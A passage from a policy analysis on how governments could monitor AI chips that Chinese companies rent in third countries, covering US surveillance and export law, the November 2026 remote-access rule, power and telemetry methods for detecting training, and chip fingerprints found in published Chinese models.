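American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these are the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combine their figure with an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the other 46 per cent, Washington has some legal claim on

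0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76 per cent

of the total. They call this a rough first estimate, and it is.

Projects worth 36 per cent of the investment had no known operator, often because they were still at the planning stage. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if Americans run none of those projects, to 84 per cent, if they run all of them. That range covers only the projects on the list. The search stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements and most of the Blackwell contracts in Southeast Asia. It looked for the kind of project that governments and large companies like to announce, so it would probably have missed a small firm that quietly rents out servers in Johor. Investment is also only a rough measure of computing power, because land prices, wages and bulk discounts differ from place to place.

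The word "operator" also covers very different businesses. The researchers' list of likely operators includes Microsoft, which rents out computing, and Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to other firms. A legal order to Equinix would therefore produce much less information than one to Microsoft.

A bigger problem for monitoring a rival is that the 48 per cent is the American-run share of all foreign computing. The American-run share of what Chinese companies rent abroad could be much lower, because they can choose the operator. Tencent used a Japanese one, and Megaspeed is from Singapore. Oracle is the obvious American exception, but that lease ended within weeks.

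### What Washington can demand from an American cloud company

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it, once investigators have the right warrant or order. Because the act is meant for criminal cases, it would help in a smuggling investigation but gives the government no general right to watch a tenant who has broken no law.

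Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act fits the purpose better. It lets the government collect foreign intelligence by targeting foreigners outside the United States, and compel American service providers to help. A special court reviews the general procedures each year but doesn't approve individual targets. The law's definition of a provider includes companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to cover renting out AI chips.

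An engineer in Shanghai who uses an American company's servers in Malaysia is therefore a possible target. In principle the government could obtain account details, messages and stored files, which might include training code or the model itself. How often it does this with AI developers is secret. A provider can't hand over records of what its customers run if it doesn't keep them, and if a customer encrypts its files and keeps the key, the provider can supply only an unreadable copy. A Singaporean or Japanese operator with no business in the United States is largely out of reach of both laws.

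Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries. A host that built a data centre to keep its data under its own law will object if the operator answers to another government.

### How renting stayed legal

The second power is the export licence, which the United States barely used on rented chips until November 2026. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning was that the seller ships nothing to the customer. That was sensible for the ordinary cloud computing of 2009, but once Washington began to restrict AI chips in 2022, it let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy.

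In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether a server in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold the computing back into China.

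In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate the whole trade. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and sorted countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies, including Japan and Australia, could receive unlimited chips for companies that didn't belong to restricted countries. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country, including the Gulf states and all the Southeast Asian hosts, got a default allowance of 790 million TPP.

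TPP stands for total processing performance, the unit in which American export rules measure chips:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation**

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format, and multiplying 1,000 by 16 gives about 16,000 TPP. A B200 does 2,250 trillion, which gives 36,000 TPP. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with less precise numbers. The country allowance came to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s, less than half of what the hypothetical site alone would hold.

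The rule would have been useful for monitoring because it would have given Washington regular reports from the companies themselves. A large operator could apply for a single approval to build around the world. In return, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and report to BIS. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

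The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls their shipment. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but WilmerHale still described it as proposed on 18 November. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, on its own or as part of a larger bill.

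BIS had urged Congress to pass the act, and WilmerHale infers from this that the agency thought it needed a new law. BIS then issued the rule without one, and WilmerHale says the rule appears to stretch the agency's existing authority. A company challenging the rule in court would surely raise this point. BIS could reply that the rule licenses chips, which it has always regulated, and merely takes account of what happens to them later. The act still matters with the rule in force because it would settle this argument.

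### The remote access rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will give a company from a restricted country access to a "significant volume" of computing power. This covers any company that is headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is. Restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and eighteen others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the rule treats Macau the same way.

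"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. At 16,000 TPP each, that is 750 H100s. If a customer used all of them for one training run of 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it could do

750 × (1 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-4. In a year it could do nearly half. The threshold is low enough to catch anyone who is training a leading model, and leaves room for a university group or a small start-up. The table compares it with the arrangements described so far, treating every Blackwell chip as a B200, making the same assumption about the Oracle lease, and supposing that the customer trains on all its chips for the full 90 days.

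| Arrangement | Chips | Million TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Training in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold in H100s | 750 | 12 | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The threshold in B200s | 333 | 12 | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 | 7 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| A fifth of the hypothetical site | 10,000 | 360 | 30 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent's order with Datasection | 15,000 | 540 | 45 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
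| Tencent's lease from Oracle | 100,000 | 3,600 | 300 | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

Even INF Tech is well over the line.

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. That should cover one operator with several buildings. It is less clear how the rule would catch a customer who rents from ten unrelated operators and connects the sites with its own software. Each operator and each supplier would see only 700 chips, so the monitoring state would have to combine ten sets of records to find all 7,000.

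According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a non-Chinese firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide it with models. On paper that deals with both the broker and the hired trainer, but BIS leaves suppliers to detect these arrangements. A company that ships servers to a data centre must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes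 that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

At the hypothetical site, BIS would hold the server maker responsible, so the server maker would ask the operator who its customers are and who owns them. The operator would then ask the Singapore company, which might have to ask its own clients. Every company in the chain wants the next delivery of chips, so each has a reason to answer. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may give the operator no right to the information. Even if every company passes on what it is told honestly, the information is limited to what the last company chooses to disclose.

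The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that bought its chips for local banks later lets a Chinese company use more than the threshold amount, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even though the chips haven't moved. Suppliers must tell each recipient this when they make a sale without a licence, according to the National Law Review. BIS says data centres that were already serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is still unclear which existing contracts qualify for the 90 days.

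An operator that applies has to tell BIS about its restricted customers. One that drops those customers instead may tell BIS nothing. An operator that does neither is assuming that BIS won't notice and that it won't need more American chips. That is unwise for a firm that plans to replace its H100s within two years, but less so for one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

BIS also now claims that much of this business was illegal all along, because the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable, with good reason. As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop what they were doing. BIS invites companies that broke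 the rule to report themselves. Any reports would give Washington a record of who rented what since 2023, but companies that believe they did nothing wrong won't come forward, and those that fear a penalty may not either.

One large exemption lets a customer use any amount of computing without a licence if it goes exclusively to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. The supplier or operator has to file a report to rely on it. Large Chinese internet companies run huge recommender systems, and the same chips can be used overnight to train a language model. Enforcing the exemption's limits therefore requires someone to check what the chips are doing, which is much harder than checking a customer's name.

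The rule's separate licence requirement for chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries exempts only customers whose ultimate parent is American, and for those the exporter must file a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. From the licence applications and monthly reports, BIS should learn the model, number and declared owner of nearly every advanced chip that lawfully enters those five countries from now on. For most of the sites where Chinese companies have been renting, that would be better information than satellites or customs records can provide. It would not cover chips that arrived before November 2026, or those that Datasection planned to install in Japan and Australia.

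### Is it better to watch a tenant or to ban one?

Some people think the ban gives up a source of intelligence. Someone who owns a chip in a Shenzhen basement can use it for years without any foreigner watching, whereas a customer who rents has an account, receives bills and can lose access overnight. To charge a customer, a cloud company has to know what kind of chip the customer used, how many and for how long. Those records supply the number of chips, their peak speed and the time used, which are three of the four factors in the formula for training compute. The fourth is utilisation, and for a well-run job a guess of 40 per cent is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of two. Satellites can't provide nearly as good an estimate, although the bill doesn't separate training from inference. If the ban leads the customer to use Chinese-made chips at home or buy from a smuggler,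 Washington loses both the records and the ability to cut off access. The ban may also help China's chip industry. Officials in Guangdong were already asking Tencent to buy Chinese chips.

The policy researcher Lennart Heim and others had earlier proposed that operators could keep records for governments and check AI companies' claims about their use of computing. Richardson and colleagues draw on that proposal.

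Supporters of the ban can accept all of this and still reply that most of the records are held by companies like Datasection, whose bills are no use to Washington unless the company or Japan hands them over. Tenants also know they may be watched. A Chinese company would probably not run sensitive military work on Oracle's servers, so the monitoring state would see most clearly the work that worries it least. And if Tan is right about why Chinese companies rent in third countries, they were already avoiding American surveillance before the ban.

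A rival monitored through the chips it rents still gets to use them to develop AI. On the assumptions in the table, the Oracle lease would have given Tencent about thirty-five times GPT-4's training compute every 90 days. Washington might have received an excellent record of this use, but Tencent would still have had the models. Tencent's president has said that the new restrictions will probably slow its next model.

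The Oracle lease was the best opportunity for monitoring, because the operator was American and the US government could have used all its powers. American officials still objected to the lease, which suggests they thought the computing was worth more to Tencent than the intelligence was to them. However, the officials who objected may not have been the ones who would have received that intelligence.

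On the public evidence, supporters of the ban have the better argument about non-American operators, because Washington was getting little information in return for the computing those operators provided to Chinese companies. It is hard to say whether they are also right about American operators, because that depends on what the government collects under Section 702, which is secret.

BIS decides licence applications one by one, so it doesn't always have to choose between the two. It could allow a Chinese tenant on condition that the operator reports the chips and hours used every month. Washington would then get usage records from Japanese or Malaysian companies that American surveillance law doesn't reach. Chinese customers would dislike the terms, but one as short of capacity as Moonshot might accept them. The risk is that, under commercial pressure, BIS stops enforcing the conditions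 and reading the reports.

### What Beijing can't compel in the Gulf

Chinese laws, like American ones, oblige the country's companies to hand over data they hold abroad to the state, Richardson and colleagues note. This helps Beijing only where Chinese companies operate. In the 775-project study, Chinese firms ran projects worth 5 per cent of the investment, counting sites inside China, and almost none of the investment in projects with a declared AI purpose. The true share is probably higher, because Chinese projects get little publicity. Outside China, their sites were mostly in African countries such as Ghana and Zambia and in parts of South Asia. Saudi Arabia was one of five countries with both American and Chinese operators, so Beijing could demand records from a Chinese cloud company there, but they would cover that company's customers and not Amazon's.

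Beijing has no legal power to make OpenAI or an American operator at the Abu Dhabi campus produce a contract, or to make G42 disclose how many chips each tenant has. The chips aren't Chinese, so installing them doesn't require a Chinese licence. According to Holland & Knight, the United States does require licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in deals that involve only companies it has approved in advance. It would know roughly what is in the building before it opened.

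China controls some of the materials that go into electronics. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and said it would review permit applications connected with advanced chips case by case. It suspended the plan a month later. China could use such a rule to force manufacturers to describe their products and buyers, but it would be a poor way to find out who rents a finished chip in Abu Dhabi, because the manufacturer may not know.

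Beijing would have to rely on spying and on what people publish or choose to tell it. American companies announce their big contracts, and those with listed shares must tell investors about their spending and major commitments. Such documents often leave out what a government most wants to know. Datasection's, for example, did not name its customer. In the Gulf, the missing information is how many chips each company uses and for how many hours.

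## Estimating how much training is done

Suppose the customer checks have worked, and the monitoring state knows that a company from the rival state rents 10,000 chips at the hypothetical site. The company may be training a new model on them, answering its users' questions, or trying out ideas on small models it will never release. The formula for training compute requires the number of chips that are training and how long they train, and the monitoring state cannot learn either from the customer's name. A government can look for both in the chips' power use, the traffic between them, the rental contract and the operator's records.

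### The rhythm of training

In each step of a large training run, thousands of chips work through their shares of the data at high power, then exchange results so that they all adjust the model in the same way. Power drops during the exchange and rises when the next step begins. Chips running inference have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at all hours and the chips answer them in batches that keep changing.

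In 2026, three teams tested how well such differences reveal training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

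*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training without a probe. Once a second, it reads nine figures that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the data or the model. Over about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the other work.

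Those error rates would be good enough for an estimate if they held up outside the laboratory. If the tenant's 10,000 chips spent half their time on training, the software would put the share at 51 per cent, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It would do badly only with small shares. If the tenant did no training, the software would still report about 3 per cent.

The chips' reports are worthless if the company that controls the chips falsifies them, but this is less of a risk in a third country. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between an operator, who could tamper with the readings, and a cloud tenant, who can't. In China the two may be on the same side, but in Malaysia the operator may be a local company that wants the US government's approval for its next delivery of chips. Its readings would then be fairly good evidence about its tenant. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software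 already collects some of the same readings. If the software took enough readings per second, Nvidia could probably run a similar test itself, though operators and their customers would probably object.

A meter on the whole building's power supply would remove the need to trust the chips' reports. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that looks for the rhythm of training steps in such a meter's readings and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the other cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Electricity companies' billing meters typically record a value every 15 or 30 minutes, so someone would have to install a special meter, with the consent of the operator or the host country.

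That test used only simulated readings, and the simulated data centre was an easier case than a shared building in Johor. One job used nine tenths of the data centre's AI power, and the task was to tell whether that job was training or inference. A tenant with a fifth of the chips would leave a much fainter rhythm in the readings. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that each training step took roughly one second, while the figures Meta published for its largest Llama 3 model imply about six, so a real monitor would have to search a wider range of step times. It could also mistake other equipment with a regular cycle for training.

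Without special equipment, monitors must rely on cruder signs, such as a building's power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training brings servers to within about 3 per cent of their maximum power, because all the chips peak together, whereas inference leaves about 21 per cent unused. A building that runs close to its limit day and night is therefore more likely to be used for training than one whose power use follows its users' waking hours. But mixing training and inference smooths a site's total power use, according to *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026), so this sign is weakest in buildings with many tenants.

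A tenant or operator can also disguise training. All three teams tried this and found that it lowered detection, in the worst case to below half, but usually slowed the evader down or required extra computing.

### Traffic, contracts and records

Training also shows in the traffic between chips. Training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) requires chips to exchange about two trillion bytes at every step. Answering users produces far less data. If 128 chips each wrote a thousand words a second, the text would total less than a megabyte each second. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to prevent training rather than detect it, by giving each group of about 128 chips fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. The group could still serve users but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. An operator could offer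 such a cluster to a customer who claims to need only inference, and a refusal would suggest that the customer may also want to train.

A foreign agency that watches only the cables out of the building sees much less, because the heavy traffic stays inside.

The length of a rental alone is weak evidence of how much training is done. The five-to-seven-year reservations in Southeast Asia are long enough for dozens of training runs, but the customers may do none. A short, large rental is stronger evidence of training. A company that rents 10,000 chips for exactly three months is probably training, since it would need chips for longer to serve users. A customer who pays extra for a fast network linking thousands of chips probably also plans to train on them.

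The operator's records are the best source, if it keeps them. A job log shows how many chips started and stopped together, which distinguishes one big run from many experiments. If a tenant runs a hundred training experiments on 100 chips each, a power meter on each chip would show that it was training, but none of the experiments will produce a leading model. Some operators rent out bare machines and leave the tenant to manage the jobs, so their logs show only that the machines were on.

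Even then a government can set an upper limit. Baker and colleagues describe a form of bookkeeping in which an AI developer declares its jobs, and a verifier checks whether they account for all the computing. Suppose the 10,000 chips are B200s. Over 90 days they provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the tenant can show that inference for its users took 12 million of these, 9.6 million remain, enough at 40 per cent utilisation for

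9.6 million × 3,600 seconds × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The tenant may have done less training than that on these chips, but it can't have done much more, unless it declared inference that never took place.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

These methods work best for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of existing text. Developers now follow pre-training with a lot of reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though it is part of training.

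An example shows how much this can distort an estimate. For each parameter, a model needs about 2 FLOP to write one token (a word or part of a word) and about 6 to learn from it. If a developer keeps one attempt in four, the model writes four tokens for every one it learns from, so writing takes 8 FLOP per parameter and learning takes 6. Writing also uses chips less efficiently, because the model produces tokens one after another. If utilisation is 10 per cent for writing and 40 per cent for learning, the chips spend 84 per cent of their time writing. These percentages are illustrative, and developers rarely publish the real ones.

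A monitor that counted only the time that looked like training would find 6 of the 14 FLOP, less than half. One that counted all of the time as training at 40 per cent utilisation would get 38, nearly three times the true figure. Better instruments wouldn't remove this error, because the chips really are doing inference most of the time. To correct it, the government has to know what the text from that inference is used for.

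Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari list reinforcement learning among the types of training they tested. Both had the most difficulty with runs in which someone had deliberately mixed a little training into a lot of inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar mix even when nobody intends to deceive, so their high accuracy may not carry over to it.

### The range for one site

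The hypothetical 100-megawatt site has room for about 70,000 H100s. The table gives plausible low and high values for every other term in the formula, assuming the monitoring state knows that the rival is a customer there but not how large a customer it is.

| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips the rival rents | 20% | 100% | 5 |
| Share of their time spent on training | 25% | 100% | 4 |
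| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Duration | 90 days | 120 days | 1.3 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **8 × 10²⁴** | **3.6 × 10²⁶** | **44** |

The two ends come from

70,000 × (1 × 10¹⁵) × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and

70,000 × (1 × 10¹⁵) × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × (1.04 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The low figure is about two fifths of the estimate for GPT-4, and the high one is eighteen times that estimate. Both are based on the same number of chips. Differences in who uses the chips and for what account for a factor of 20 between the figures, while utilisation and duration together account for a factor of only 2.2. If a government recounted the cooling units and raised its estimate from 70,000 chips to 75,000, both figures would rise by 7 per cent. If it learned from the operator that the rival rents a fifth of the site, the high figure would fall to 7 × 10²⁵.

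The narrow range for duration assumes that the government has some idea of when the run began and ended. If the run could have lasted anywhere from one to six months, the estimates range from 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁶, a factor of 200. Uncertainty about the user and the workload still contributes a factor of 20, and uncertainty about timing and utilisation contributes the remaining factor of 10.

Utilisation is the safest of the four to guess. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model. Baker and colleagues list estimating a given job's utilisation as an unsolved research problem, but they need more precision because they want to catch a state that hides a small part of its computing. For a rough total, an error of a quarter either way is tolerable.

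Some evidence also suggests that Chinese tenants belong in the upper part of the range for training. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Tencent's executives described their own needs similarly. If this pattern is general, the Nvidia chips a Chinese company rents abroad are more likely to be used for training than its average chip. However, a company with many users in Southeast Asia would also have good reason to run inference for them in Malaysia.

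### Training across several sites

A developer can train a model on chips in more than one building. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own fast network between them. Companies that rent chips in different countries have slower links, and in ordinary training the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the waiting. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small models, this cut communication by a factor of about 500 with little or no loss of quality. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. It reported that the chips were busy 83 per cent of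 the time, compared with 96 per cent when all were in the United States.

That model needed only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the low estimate for the hypothetical site. The DeepMind team left larger models and larger numbers of groups for further study, so the size of the loss for a leading model is uncertain. But even a loss of a fifth would only lower the high estimate from 3.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a small change next to the other uncertainties.

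Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so a government may have to watch fairly small data centres. Fourteen such sites would hold as many H100s as the hypothetical one, and each would need only about 7 megawatts. Someone measuring the power at one site would still see training, because the chips inside it still work in step, but wouldn't see that thirteen other sites are working on the same model. Fourteen reports of a medium-sized run look far less alarming than one report of a very large run, and the monitoring state can add them up only if it knows that the customers are the same or connected.

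### Working backwards from a finished model

Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a government can then estimate the training compute without knowing anything about the data centre. The usual approximation for pre-training is

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.**

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as much, another 4. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

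DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported using 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China) for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives an average speed per chip of about 33 per cent of the 16-bit peak. The company's claims about its model and its chips are therefore consistent with each other, though that doesn't prove either.

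Anyone can find the number of parameters in the published files, but the number of training tokens is the developer's own figure, and some developers don't give one. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments, so it gives something close to a minimum for the computing the developer used. A count of chips gives something close to a maximum, so a government that has both figures can estimate a range.

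### Which chips trained China's leading models

A published model can also hold traces of the chips used to make it. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reported on 12 November 2026 that traces in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

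The method relies on the random-looking numbers that software fills a model with before training. The software calculates them from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, and the number of cores determines where in the model each number goes. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 cores, B200s and B300s have 148, and GB200s and GB300s, which Nvidia sells together with its own central processors, have 152.

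Training changes most of these numbers, but those for symbols that never appear in the training text can keep their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged numbers.

The evidence that the method works is strong. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. DePue calculated that the best accidental match in so large a search would be about 8 standard deviations above chance, and the strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. He also ran the ordinary software on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none.

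Chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD could leave the same layout if someone switched off half of their processing units. Small differences in arithmetic between AMD and Nvidia chips rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the other five models, DePue considers it very unlikely but doesn't rule it out. That seems fair, since a developer would have little reason to disable half of an expensive chip.

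Outside checks are still incomplete. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports DePue's claim that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he didn't name, confirmed the results. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers. In mid-November, the public code covered five sets of model files, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

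DePue then estimated how many chips each model needed. He applied the formula for parameters and tokens and assumed the chips ran at 35 per cent utilisation for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Chips the traces match | Number of chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
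| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, isn't in the table because it seems to be a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the ranges are very wide, and DePue and his colleagues said they weren't confident in these counts, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

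The traces identify only the chips that produced the starting numbers. A developer could start a model on a few Blackwell chips and train it on other kinds of chips, or build on an older model and inherit its traces. But a company with thousands of other chips seems to have little reason to borrow a Blackwell server just to start a run, so Blackwell chips probably did the training too.

The traces also don't reveal where the chips were, which is the larger gap for a government that monitors chips in third countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had both acquired servers with GB300s and used GB300s in Thailand. The traces in Kimi K3 are consistent with either account. A senior American official had said that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic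 are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, points out that a Chinese company could also have used such chips remotely in Malaysia, where Nvidia was allowed to sell them. To determine whether a company used smuggled chips or rented them abroad, a government has to go back to shipping records and rental contracts.

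The newest Tencent model that DePue could assess matched training on Hopper chips, although Tencent had reportedly ordered 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection eleven months earlier. Tencent may not have received them in time, may have used them for inference, or may have trained a model on them that it hasn't released. The result is at least a reason not to assume that every chip in a rental contract is already being used to train a leading model.

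The method will probably become less useful. It works only on models whose files are public, and DePue found no trace in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The official who spoke about Inner Mongolia had expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before its next release. Other developers can also remove such signs now that they know what to look for.

### What 2,300 and 15,000 chips could train

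INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and the 15,000 in Tencent's order could do just over 10²⁶. The figures for finished models can be used to test both parts of Tan's claim that 2,300 chips are enough for fine-tuning but orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model.

Fine-tuning needs far less than this. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 10 billion tokens, which is a lot for fine-tuning, would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. INF Tech's cluster could do that in under twenty minutes. Heavy reinforcement learning would take much longer, but a company that wanted only ordinary fine-tuning would have no use for 2,300 chips over several months.

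INF Tech's cluster could repeat all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in under three weeks. DePue's best estimate is that Kimi K3, one of the strongest models with public files, was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 chips, and INF Tech's cluster falls within that range. Even his highest estimate, 8,000 chips, is only three and a half times the size of the cluster.

Tan's claim is more plausible for the largest American models. Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. INF Tech's chips would need more than seven years to do that much computing, and the 15,000 chips in Tencent's order would need about fourteen months. Some of the leading American companies' 2026 models probably took more, but the companies don't publish their training compute.

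Whether 2,300 chips are enough therefore depends on whether the monitoring state means the American or the Chinese frontier. Matching the biggest American runs would take about thirty times as many. The chips seem to be enough to train a new model close to the best that Chinese companies have published, provided that the developer already knows how to train one. A company that also has to run its experiments on the same chips will take longer. This does not show that INF Tech trained such a model, and its reported work on finance and science may not have needed one.

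## Inspection by agreement in a third country

The monitoring state could estimate from outside only that a rival's training at the hypothetical 100-megawatt site used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of 44 to 1. Suppose the operator lets inspectors in and shows them the customer list and job logs. They find that the rival rents a fifth of the site's 70,000 H100s and trains on them half the time. Only utilisation and the length of the run remain uncertain, and the range narrows to between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

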